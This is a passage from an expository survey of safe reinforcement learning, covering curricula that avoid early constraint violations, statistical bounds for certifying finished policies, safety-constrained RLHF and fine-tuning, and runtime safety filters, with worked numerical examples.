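These experiments support SCG's approach to choosing tasks, but as in SOOPER's race-car trial, five runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

### What the regret figures measure

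Koprulu and colleagues state that SCG "does not provide any guarantees for the constraint violation regret" accumulated by the end of training. The evidence that its final policies are safe is experimental. The researchers suggest that a learner with its own safety guarantee could help.

Training regret covers only the tasks each curriculum chose, so the main comparison scores different methods on different tasks. Suppose an agent spends 900 episodes on easy tasks at zero cost, then 100 episodes on target tasks at an expected cost of 2 per episode. Its training regret is 200. If its policies had been run on the target tasks for all 1,000 episodes at that same expected cost, its regret would have been 2,000.

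The first figure is the right measure of harm during training, because the agent never ran its early policies on the target tasks. The second indicates when the agent became ready for those tasks. The paper reports both. In the maze, SCG's regret on the target distribution was the last to level off, so a developer who stopped training early could still have an unsafe policy.

### When the first tasks are unsafe

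SCG also depends on the initial context distribution, from which it draws its first tasks. Koprulu and colleagues warn that if its support is unsafe, SCG may need several rounds to find safe contexts. Training can then go round in a loop:

1. The curriculum samples contexts from an unsafe region.
2. The agent violates the constraint in most or all of them.
3. The curriculum finds few or no safe contexts to build on.
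4. The agent updates its policy, the curriculum updates its distribution, and the next round begins.

A simple model shows how long the loop can last. Keep the policy and the distribution fixed, and suppose that each sampled context has a 1% chance of being safe for that policy, independently of the others. With 20 samples, the chance that a round contains at least one safe context is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

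Finding the first safe context therefore takes about 1/0.18, or 5.5, rounds on average, which is 110 episodes. If each unsafe context has an expected cost 5 above the limit, the regret is about 540. The chance of finding no safe context in ten rounds is still 13%.

Taking more samples per round hardly helps. With 40 samples, the average number of rounds needed to find a safe context falls to three, but those rounds contain 121 episodes. Starting with a higher share of safe contexts matters much more. With 20 samples per round, finding a safe context takes about 50 rounds on average if only one in a thousand is safe, but usually just one round if one in ten is safe.

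If the support of the curriculum's distribution contains no safe context, sampling from it can't find one, so either the curriculum needs a wider distribution or the agent needs a better policy. If every goal is deep inside a hazard, the agent can't reach any of them safely, and the curriculum has to include goals elsewhere. If the goals are beyond the hazards and a safe detour exists, the agent can learn to take it, but it may incur many violations first.

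A policy can be better in this sense without being useful. As PPO-Lagrangian increases the penalty on cost, the agent may learn to stay near its starting point. Its tasks then become safe and its regret stops growing, but it still has to learn to reach a goal.

Unlike the simple model, SCG doesn't need a safe context in its first phase. It compares each context's cost with the median cost in the success buffer. Suppose the buffer holds contexts with costs of 3, 5, 8 and 11, and the threshold c₀ is 1. None of them meets the threshold, but the median is 6.5, so a new context with a cost of 6 would count as successful. The contexts with costs of 3 and 5 are below the median by 3.5 and 1.5, so at the start of the phase they receive 70% and 30% of the weight, and the other two receive none.

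The distribution can therefore move towards lower-cost tasks before the agent finds a safe one. SCG also searches more widely around higher-cost contexts and narrows the search as costs approach c₀. In this example, if the highest cost so far is 11, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.4 around the context with cost 3 and 0.8 around the one with cost 5.

This works well if cost falls gradually between the first tasks and the safe ones. If all the first tasks are equally costly, the median doesn't indicate which direction is safer. Each context's cost comes from a single episode, so it may be low by luck. The phase ends only when the median cost of the whole buffer falls to c₀, so one safe context isn't enough. The simple model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the time SCG needs.

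The published experiments provide little evidence about how SCG performs when training starts from unsafe tasks. In the maze, its first tasks were easy, with goals along the hazard-free bottom row. Koprulu and colleagues varied the phases, the annealing and the cost threshold in their ablations, but not the initial distribution.

A developer can use other methods to avoid or soften an unsafe start. They require different things in advance.

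| Method | What the developer needs | Violations early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safe first tasks by hand | Tasks that are safe and also useful practice for the target | Usually fewer |
| Let a teacher interrupt the agent | Warning states around every danger, and a way to rescue the agent | Few or none |
| Tighten the limit gradually | The final limit, and a setting where early violations do little harm | Allowed |

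### Choosing safe tasks by hand

In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) designed a sequence of seven navigation tasks in which hazards gradually become harder to avoid. Each task is meant to teach a new skill, such as going around a hazard instead of straight to the goal. The cost limit was 5. In one version, the agent changed tasks at fixed times. In an adaptive version, it moved on only after enough training periods in which it completed an episode and its expected cost was within a chosen multiple of the limit.

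Most agents with the fixed schedule had less regret than agents that trained only on the final task, and they earned about the same return. For PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive version reduced regret further. Toonen and Simão attribute this to a smaller spike in cost at the start of training. The agents had already learned to move and reach goals in easy tasks, so they made fewer basic mistakes near the hazards.

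The adaptive agent may never reach the final task. Most PPO-Lagrangian agents did, but many agents trained with two other algorithms did not. Low regret is less impressive for those agents because they never attempted the hardest task. A schedule with fixed times guarantees that the agent reaches the final task, but possibly before it is ready.

In this approach, a person has to find the safe tasks instead of the agent. That's reasonable for a maze, where anyone can see the hazards, but harder when nobody knows which tasks are dangerous. Toonen and Simão say it is unclear how to design new tasks automatically so that the agent remains safe in them.

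### A teacher that interrupts the agent

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) keep the dangerous task unchanged but stop the agent before it does damage. Their method, CISR, has a teacher with a fixed set of interventions, such as training wheels on a bicycle. Each intervention consists of trigger states and a rule for moving the agent, called the student, from a trigger state to a safe one.

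The student can't violate the original constraint during training if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no action taken outside the trigger states can lead directly to an unsafe state. The student then always enters a safe trigger state before it could reach an unsafe one, and the teacher moves it away.

The student must also learn to stay safe without the teacher, so CISR limits how often it may need rescuing. Suppose the final policy may reach an unsafe state in at most 10% of episodes. If the teacher's rescues always work and the student needs at most 0.1 rescues per episode on average, its policy will also stay within the 10% limit without the teacher, because any failure would have to pass through a state where the teacher used to intervene.

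The choice of intervention affects how fast the student learns. Turchetta and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous lakes. When the teacher sent the student back to the start after each mistake, the student didn't explore enough to reach the goal. When the teacher sent it back only one step, it reached the goal but came to depend on being rescued. CISR found a better sequence, which begins with the one-step reset and later switches to sending the student back to the start, by training 30 students one after another and adjusting the curriculum after each.

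In the second test, Lunar Lander, the student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. The interventions catch the spacecraft at the edge of a narrow or a wide funnel above the pad. The table gives averages over ten students for each type of training.

| Training | Failures during training | Final failure rate | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |
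| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |

The sequence reduced training failures by a factor of almost 800, but its final policies failed slightly more often than those of students without a teacher. If that difference is real, the extra failures would outnumber the ones avoided in training after about 47,000 landings. It may be chance, since the final policies of students with noisy sensors failed less often under the same curriculum (10.5%) than without a teacher (11.8%). The trade-off was clearer with the narrow funnel, which had the fewest training failures but by far the least safe final policies, because its students never experienced large parts of the environment.

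The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, but someone has to know where the dangers begin and build an intervention that works, which requires at least local knowledge of how the system moves. Turchetta and colleagues give aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance as examples of systems that come close to absolute safety. The Lunar Lander interventions were imperfect, so a few training failures remained. Toonen and Simão also object that CISR treats safety as avoiding certain states altogether, whereas many problems allow a limited amount of cost.

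### Tightening the limit during training

A developer can also keep the tasks the same and change the constraint. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agents* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) studies agents that earn a reward only if the cost of the whole episode stays within a budget. An untrained agent very rarely earns a reward under a strict budget, so the method starts with a generous one and lowers it as the agent improves. At each step, it uses the lowest budget, down to the final one, at which the agent still earns a chosen average reward (0.5 in the experiments).

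Their theorem concerns a problem like the one with 12 junctions. Every path through a tree of two-way choices ends at a goal. Costs rise from left to right, and only the leftmost path is within the final budget. The lower-cost half of the paths falls within the first budget, so the agent learns to turn left at the first junction. Roughly a quarter of all paths fall within the next budget, and the agent learns the second turn.

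For a tree of depth H, the number of episodes grows as H³ with this curriculum and as 2ᴴ when the strict budget applies from the start. The theorem's formula, with a 5% chance of failure, gives about 2,750 episodes for H = 12 and 12,400 for H = 20. Without the curriculum, an agent that chooses at random needs on average 4,096 episodes for H = 12 and about a million for H = 20 just to find the right path once. The result relies on costs that are neatly ordered across the tree, so it shows what a curriculum can achieve in a favourable case.

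In experiments, the method also outperformed training under the final budget in grid worlds with lava and in mathematics problems for language models, where the budget limited the length of the answer. On one set of problems, a small model trained with the curriculum and run on a laptop answered correctly within the length limit 74% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained under the strict limit throughout.

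Tzannetos and colleagues aim for good performance under the final constraint and do not try to avoid violations during training. Their early budgets deliberately allow costs above the final limit. This is harmless when the cost is a few extra words, but it would be unacceptable to let a robot hit ten people per episode early in training, even if the final limit were zero. SCG and CISR do try to avoid violations during training, but they limit expected cost, whereas Tzannetos and colleagues' final budget applies to every episode.

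In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023) assume that the agent trains in a simulator or a supervised laboratory with a relaxed cost limit, and must meet the strict limit once deployed. They tested schedules that lower the limit at fixed times and a dynamic one that waits until the agent's return and cost have settled before lowering it. In a Safety Gym task where a simulated car presses buttons, CPO agents with these schedules earned more reward than agents trained under the strict limit throughout, at similar final costs, and the dynamic schedule did best.

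A fixed schedule lets one calculate the worst total violation in advance, provided the agent obeys each temporary limit. For example, if the limit falls steadily from 50 to 25 over 1,000 episodes, the total excess above 25 is at most about 12,500. But Shperberg and colleagues warn that the agent may fall behind the schedule and finish training with a policy that still exceeds the final limit.

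## Testing a finished policy

A developer can catch an unsafe final policy before deployment by freezing it and running it in new episodes, which doesn't require a model of the environment. The test gives a statistical bound on the failure rate, such as at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The developer has to freeze every setting that affects behaviour. A language model, for example, picks each piece of its answer at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers to one prompt from the same model at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Passing a test at 0.7 would therefore not have shown that the model was safe at 1.0.

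### Counting failures

Suppose an episode counts as a failure if a robot hits anything, and the policy fails with the same unknown probability p in each episode, independently of the others. The chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, that is just under 5%. A policy with a higher failure rate would have an even smaller chance of passing. After 2,995 clean episodes, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. In general, the upper bound after n clean episodes is

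$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good once n is above about 30.

| Clean trials | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the target, gets through 2,995 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. With a longer test of 30,000 episodes, the developer can allow up to 20 failures and still show that p is at most 0.001, and the same policy passes 92% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models, gives the exact bound for any number of failures.

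The developer has to set the number of episodes in advance. Someone who keeps adding episodes until the bound looks good enough has more than a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy.

### Bounding expected cost

A CMDP limits expected cost, so the size of each violation matters as well as its frequency. If the cost of every episode is between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound from the average cost $\bar{c}$ of n test episodes. With confidence 1 − δ,

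$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\bar{c}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For C = 100 and 95% confidence, the last term falls to 1 after 14,979 episodes. A policy then passes if its average cost in the test is at least 1 below the limit. The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of this margin, so cautious policies can be certified with far fewer episodes. With a limit of 25, a policy that averages 24 needs 14,979 episodes, while one that averages 15 needs 150.

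Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of costs, while Student's t-test uses the measured spread. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the t-test needs about 271 episodes for a margin of 1. But it assumes the average cost follows a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong when harm is rare. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest. Its expected cost is 1, twice the limit. In 13% of tests with 200 episodes, no costly episode occurs, so the measured spread is zero and the t-test passes the policy with an upper bound of zero.

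When every test episode has zero cost, bounding the probability of a nonzero cost gives a tighter bound on expected cost than Hoeffding's inequality does. After 299 such episodes, that probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Since an episode's cost cannot exceed 100, the expected cost is at most 1 with the same confidence.

### Why no sample proves a limit of zero

No number of clean episodes can show that a policy never fails, because a policy with a small failure rate could easily have produced them. For example, a policy that fails once in a million episodes has a 99.7% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. More clean episodes lower the upper bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. This matters for experiments with a cost limit of exactly zero, such as Koprulu and colleagues'. Only a proof about the environment itself, such as the formal verification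 of a Lyapunov certificate, can rule out failure entirely.

The claim that a language model has zero probability of giving a harmful answer is unprovable and usually false. Nazeri and colleagues point out that this probability is "rarely exactly zero" because the models choose their words at random. Their algorithm can prove that it is above zero by searching for harmful answers and adding up their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so anyone with access to these numbers can calculate the exact probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces.

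If a search finds two different harmful answers to a prompt, with probabilities of one in a million and three in ten million, the true probability of harm for that prompt is at least 1.3 in a million. Random sampling would need about 770,000 answers on average to produce either of them. This lower bound is certain if the judge that labels answers as harmful is right. It can show that a model breaks a safety limit, but not that it meets one.

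### Choosing between checkpoints

Developers often save versions of a policy during training, called checkpoints, test them all and keep the best. If they use the same test results to choose a checkpoint and to certify it, the 95% bound no longer holds. If 20 checkpoints all have a failure rate just above 0.001, each has a chance of almost 5% of passing a test with 2,995 episodes. The chance that at least one passes is about 64% if the tests are independent, as in the earlier example with 20 training runs.

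A simple correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 checkpoints must then pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 5,989 clean episodes instead of 2,995. The correction works even if all the checkpoints are tested on the same scenarios. The requirement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, reaching 9,899 episodes for 1,000.

Still, 20 tests of that length take 119,780 episodes. Choosing a checkpoint first and testing it afterwards usually takes fewer. The developer could run each checkpoint for 500 episodes, pick one, and test only that one on 2,995 new episodes, for a total of 12,995. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a method that follows the same principle, using a fifth of the recorded episodes to find a candidate and the other four fifths for a single safety test.

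If the candidate fails, the developer can't adjust it and repeat the test on the same data, because the new version would be partly fitted to those data. A retest needs new episodes and a stricter confidence level.

### One policy or the training method

The same formula applies to training runs, with each run counted as one trial. SOOPER's race-car experiment could provide at most five safe runs, which would still allow a failure rate of up to 45%. Lowering this figure to 5% would take 59 safe runs. Thousands of test episodes with one policy do not help, because they all depend on the same training run.

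A developer who will deploy only one policy can test it directly, and that test is enough even if most other runs of the algorithm would have failed. The algorithm's failure rate matters when other people will use it to train policies they will not test, or when an agent will keep retraining after deployment.

Testing an algorithm properly requires training many policies and then running each one long enough to decide whether it is safe. With 59 policies and 2,995 episodes for each, this takes 176,705 test episodes in addition to the training.

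### Tests built into training

A Seldonian algorithm includes the test, so it returns a policy only if the policy passes. The user defines a measure of unsafe behaviour g, which is at most zero for an acceptable policy, and a permitted error δ. The algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned policy})\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where the probability covers the random data and training. If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that this option is necessary because there may be too little data for any algorithm to be confident. The developer can then keep using an existing policy. If there is no acceptable policy to fall back on, the approach is much less useful.

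"No Solution Found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a policy would satisfy the guarantee. The share of returned policies that are unsafe can also be well above δ. Suppose δ is 5% and an algorithm trains 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are slightly unsafe and 100 are safe. If its test passes all the safe candidates and wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones, it returns 145 policies, and 45 of them, or 31%, are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because 45 is less than 5% of the 1,000 candidates. A developer therefore needs a training method that usually produces safe candidates as well as a reliable test.

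High-confidence policy improvement can test a candidate policy on episodes recorded under older policies, which avoids the harm a bad candidate could do in a live test. The usual method weights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. In the two-route example, if the old policy took the short route 10% of the time and the new one would take it half the time, each recorded trip on the short route counts five times. If the old policy never took that route, the method cannot estimate the route's cost.

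*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar test repeatedly. The car switches to a candidate policy only if the lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. Each update has its own chance of error, so the confidence level for one update does not hold for a long series of updates.

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, combine testing with an evolutionary search, which tries random changes to a policy and moves towards the ones that work better. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

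1. Search for a policy that is safe and earns a high reward in every scenario on a list.
2. Test the policy on new random scenarios.
3. If it fails in any of them, add those scenarios to the list and start again.

The algorithm stops when a policy passes. If its computing budget runs out first, it reports that it found no solution. It aims to return a policy that, with 99% confidence, breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward in at most 1% of scenarios. A single test at this standard needs 459 scenarios with no failures, according to the formula above.

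The proof covers only a single test, not repeated ones. If ten unsafe candidates each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be almost 10%. In practice, the tests seem long enough to make up for this. Curcio and colleagues require well over 1,000 scenarios without a failure, and a policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 new ones. Even over 200 tests, the overall chance of error would stay below 1%.

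They also tested 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, checking only for unsafe states such as falls. By a count of their results, 19 failed. A single fall was enough to fail, so a policy that falls in 0.2% of scenarios would usually fail. The result shows that most of these policies are not fully reliable, but not that all 19 have a failure rate above 1%.

### Language models under a safety constraint

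Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. Safe RLHF learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm and limits the expected harm score, which makes the problem a CMDP with one answer per episode. It uses a Lagrangian method and doesn't guarantee that the final model stays within the limit.

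Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test. They divide the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the model has to keep its average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation within the cost limit, so that it will probably pass the test. They then use a t-test on the test set to calculate an upper bound on expected cost, and return the model only if the bound is within the limit. An appendix gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

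None of 30 small training runs with a permitted error of 10% returned an unsafe model. By the formula for trials with no failures, the true failure rate is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the permitted error. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this bound suggests, because the runs resampled the same data and were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment supports the cautious training but does not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

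A larger experiment used 4,000 test prompts and five cost limits. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, but there was only one run for each limit. The extra caution did not obviously make the answers less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

A limit on expected harm still allows serious harm on a few prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) instead limit the share of examples on which a model gets noticeably worse. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a new task. They measure how far the log-probability of each of 5,000 safe example answers has dropped since fine-tuning began, and allow the drop to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of them.

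That share changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with an upper bound that changes continuously. With the settings in their main experiments, the constraint simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,0)\;\le\;0.005$$

where Δᵢ is the drop for example i. If more than 5% of the examples had drops above 0.1, this average would exceed 0.005. The method therefore still limits an average, but an improvement on one example can't offset a drop on another, just as in constraint violation regret. At each update, the algorithm changes the fine-tuning step by the smallest amount needed to respect the constraint.

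In the hardest tests, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful answers. The table gives the share of 700 held-out harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer when the new task was judging whether a text is positive or negative. An automatic classifier labeled the answers as harmful or not.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
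| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint prevented almost all of the deterioration, but it limits only the change from the starting model, so the Llama model still gave harmful answers to more than three quarters of these prompts. The results are averages over three training runs. The algorithm estimates the constraint from small batches of the safety examples, and Entesari and Fazlyab note that sampling noise can cause violations. A developer could add a held-out test with a confidence bound, which they did not do.

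### Probably approximately safe policies

A policy is probably approximately safe if, with high confidence, its chance of violating the constraint is below a stated value. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses bounds on this chance to decide what an agent should practise next.

One method first trains a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes and records 1,000 test episodes. From these, it estimates a small region of states where the policy seems reliably safe and a larger one that also includes doubtful states. A neural network that compresses images into a few numbers helps find other states similar to the doubtful ones. The agent then trains for another 100,000 episodes from starting points that tend to lead to doubtful states, and the method estimates both regions again.

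The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. They set the permitted error at 0.1%.

| Task | After the first phase | After targeted practice | After more ordinary PPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

Targeted practice narrowed the bounds more than any other method tested. The next best method, an adversarial curriculum, gave bounds of 9–24% on Ant and 10–19% on CartPole. A policy can have narrow bounds and still be unsafe. If these CartPole bounds are right, the policy violates the constraint in at least one episode in ten.

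For certification alone, counting violations would be more precise. If 120 of 1,000 new episodes contained a violation, a Clopper–Pearson interval at 99.9% confidence would run from about 9% to 16%. The more complicated method is useful because it shows where the policy is unreliable, so the agent can practise there.

The published upper bounds may also be too low. With two fitted parameters and no violations in 1,000 episodes, the paper's main theorem gives a bound of 0.92%, while the simplified formula used for its results gives 0.47%. The method also assumes that all starting states are safe and that the recorded episodes are representative of deployment.

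### When a passed test stops applying

Like an average cost, a failure rate measured in testing depends on the mix of contexts. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.1% and no context later becomes more than ten times as common, the rate can rise to at most 1%. The test gives no bound for contexts that never appeared in it. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same, and warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. People who search for failures can quickly make rare prompts common.

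Even if nothing changes after testing, a low failure rate causes many failures in heavy use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the evaluation.

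The method estimates the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer has appeared yet, and extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries. It assumes that the negative logarithm of this probability for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.001. The negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the forecast probability for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about 2%.

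In tests on questions about dangerous substances, these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They can warn a developer of a risk even when testing finds no failures, but the forecasts have no guaranteed error rate.

A test also depends on the person or model that judges harm. If a classifier catches only half of all failures, 2,995 episodes without an alarm show a failure rate of at most 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it never recognises one kind of harm, the test gives no bound for that kind. If it flags safe behaviour as harmful, the test can reject good policies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that cost models trained on comparisons can score safe answers as unsafe, and replaces them with a classifier trained on absolute safety labels.

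A cost limit is hard to interpret when the cost scores are learned from comparisons. The standard training method uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but change which models meet a limit of zero. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. Their guarantee is valid for the learned score, but a score of zero may not separate safe answers from harmful ones.

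Any further learning creates a new policy, to which the old test does not apply. When Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on data with only 5% harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 35% to 42.5%, and they cite earlier evidence that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety. A developer who updates a policy every week therefore has to test every version. To be 95% confident that all 52 versions from a year each fail in at most 0.1% of episodes, the developer needs to run 6,944 test episodes per version without a failure.

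### Testing in a simulator

These sample sizes are much easier to reach in a simulator. If an episode takes one second to simulate, 2,995 episodes take 50 minutes on one processor core. A test for a failure rate of one in a million takes about 35 days on one core, or 50 minutes on 1,000 cores.

Repeated testing during training takes more computing time. Curcio and colleagues needed 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 cores to train a simulated humanoid robot, or 10,911 hours on a single core by their estimate. Standard algorithms without a guarantee took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor. Much of the difference comes from the evolutionary search, which uses far more simulated experience than those algorithms. A developer could therefore save computing time by training with a faster method and testing the result.

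Simulating more episodes reduces sampling error but not errors in the simulator. Suppose a policy fails in at most 0.1% of simulated episodes, but up to 1% of real episodes would end differently because the floor is more slippery than in the simulator. The real failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%, however many episodes the developer simulates. Curcio and colleagues partly address this by adding small random errors to the robots' sensors and motors. Their algorithm still found policies that passed, but they leave tests on physical robots to future work.

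A developer can use the simulator to find and remove common failures, then run a smaller test on the real system. If the policy completes 299 real episodes without a failure, its real failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, even if the simulator was inaccurate.

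## Combining guarantees with fast learning

A test before release can reject an unsafe policy, but it can't repair the policy or prevent harm while the agent is learning. Researchers have therefore tried to combine a fast learner with a guarantee from another source. Some put a filter between the agent and the environment to replace unsafe actions. Others train the agent in simulation, with a safety margin for the simulator's errors. Another proposal instead adds a curriculum to a learner that already has a guarantee.

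### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A runtime filter, also called a shield, checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces the action if it is unsafe. SOOPER's fallback to a safe prior policy is similar, except that the agent does not regain control until the next episode.

A filter has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless now and still make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A filter that checks only for contact would let the car get closer than 10 metres, when no action can prevent the crash. A filter with an exact model of the brakes starts braking at 10 metres. If the modelled brakes are half as strong as the real ones, the filter starts at 20 metres, which is safe but slower. If they are twice as strong, it starts at 5 metres,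 and the car hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a filter that plans ahead. The user supplies an approximate model of the system, a bound on the model's error, and a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each time step, the filter looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints for every error within the bound and ends in that set. It picks the sequence closest to what the agent proposed and applies only its first action.

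Adding such a filter only after training can make a good policy perform worse. The filter repeatedly corrects the agent as it moves towards a constraint, which makes its movement jerky and inefficient. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead trained the agent with the filter in place. They also penalised each correction by its squared size, and began every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. In experiments with a small drone, simulated and real, they report that these changes eliminated violations during training, reduced the data the agent needed and improved its final performance.

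A filtered agent can learn faster because it spends no episodes on crashes or on states it should never enter. However, it may come to depend on the filter and behave unsafely without it. In that case, the filter is part of the final policy, and the developer has to include it in any test before release.

### When a filter costs no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce reward, even though it takes choices away from the agent. The filter uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and it blocks an action only if the action could take the system out of that set.

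The filter leaves a policy unchanged if it always stays in the set, and keeps every other policy inside the set. The filtered agent can therefore learn any safe behaviour, including the best one. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, filtered agents had no violations during training, and their final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set and that the environment does not change. An action counts as safe only if all its possible outcomes are safe, so the designer also needs a bound on random disturbances. If a large enough gust could push a drone into a wall from anywhere, no state would be safe. SOOPER's proof does not meet this requirement because it uses Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

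The theorem covers the reward a convergent algorithm eventually reaches, but does not bound the number of episodes needed. Its comparison also includes only policies that never fail. In the two-route example, if any cost counts as a failure, the filter always sends the agent along the long route, for a reward of 0, while the best policy under the cost limit of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5. A perfect filter can therefore lose reward when some cost is acceptable.

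### Filters with a cost budget

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a filter that allows some cost. Before each step, it divides the unused part of the cost limit d by the number of steps left in the episode:

$$\tau_t = g_t\,\frac{d-\text{cost so far}}{\text{steps left}}$$

The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action's cost would exceed $\tau_t$, the filter replaces the action with a fallback. The table shows the threshold for a limit of 10, episodes of 100 steps and $g_t$ = 1.

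| Steps taken | Cost so far | Threshold for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.04 |

If no action exceeds the threshold, the total cost stays within d in every episode, which is stronger than a limit on expected cost. An action within the threshold uses at most an equal share of what is left of d, so the threshold for the remaining steps can't fall unless $g_t$ does, although Tomashevskiy describes the filter as tightening once cost has accumulated. The last row of the table can occur only if some earlier action cost more than the filter should have allowed.

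Equal shares can also leave part of the budget unused, as they did with Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov allowances. At the start of the episode, the filter would block a valuable action with a cost of 1, even if the agent incurred no other cost.

The guarantee holds only if the cost estimates are correct and every state the agent reaches has a fallback action whose cost is below the threshold. The filter checks only the immediate cost, so it doesn't stop the agent from entering states with no such action, like that of the car 7 metres from the wall.

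Tomashevskiy tested the filter in four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. A deep Q-network, which is a neural network that estimates the value of each available action, controlled the car. With the filter, the average collision rate fell by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Cost in these tests measured how close the car came to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, so limiting cost did not directly limit collisions.

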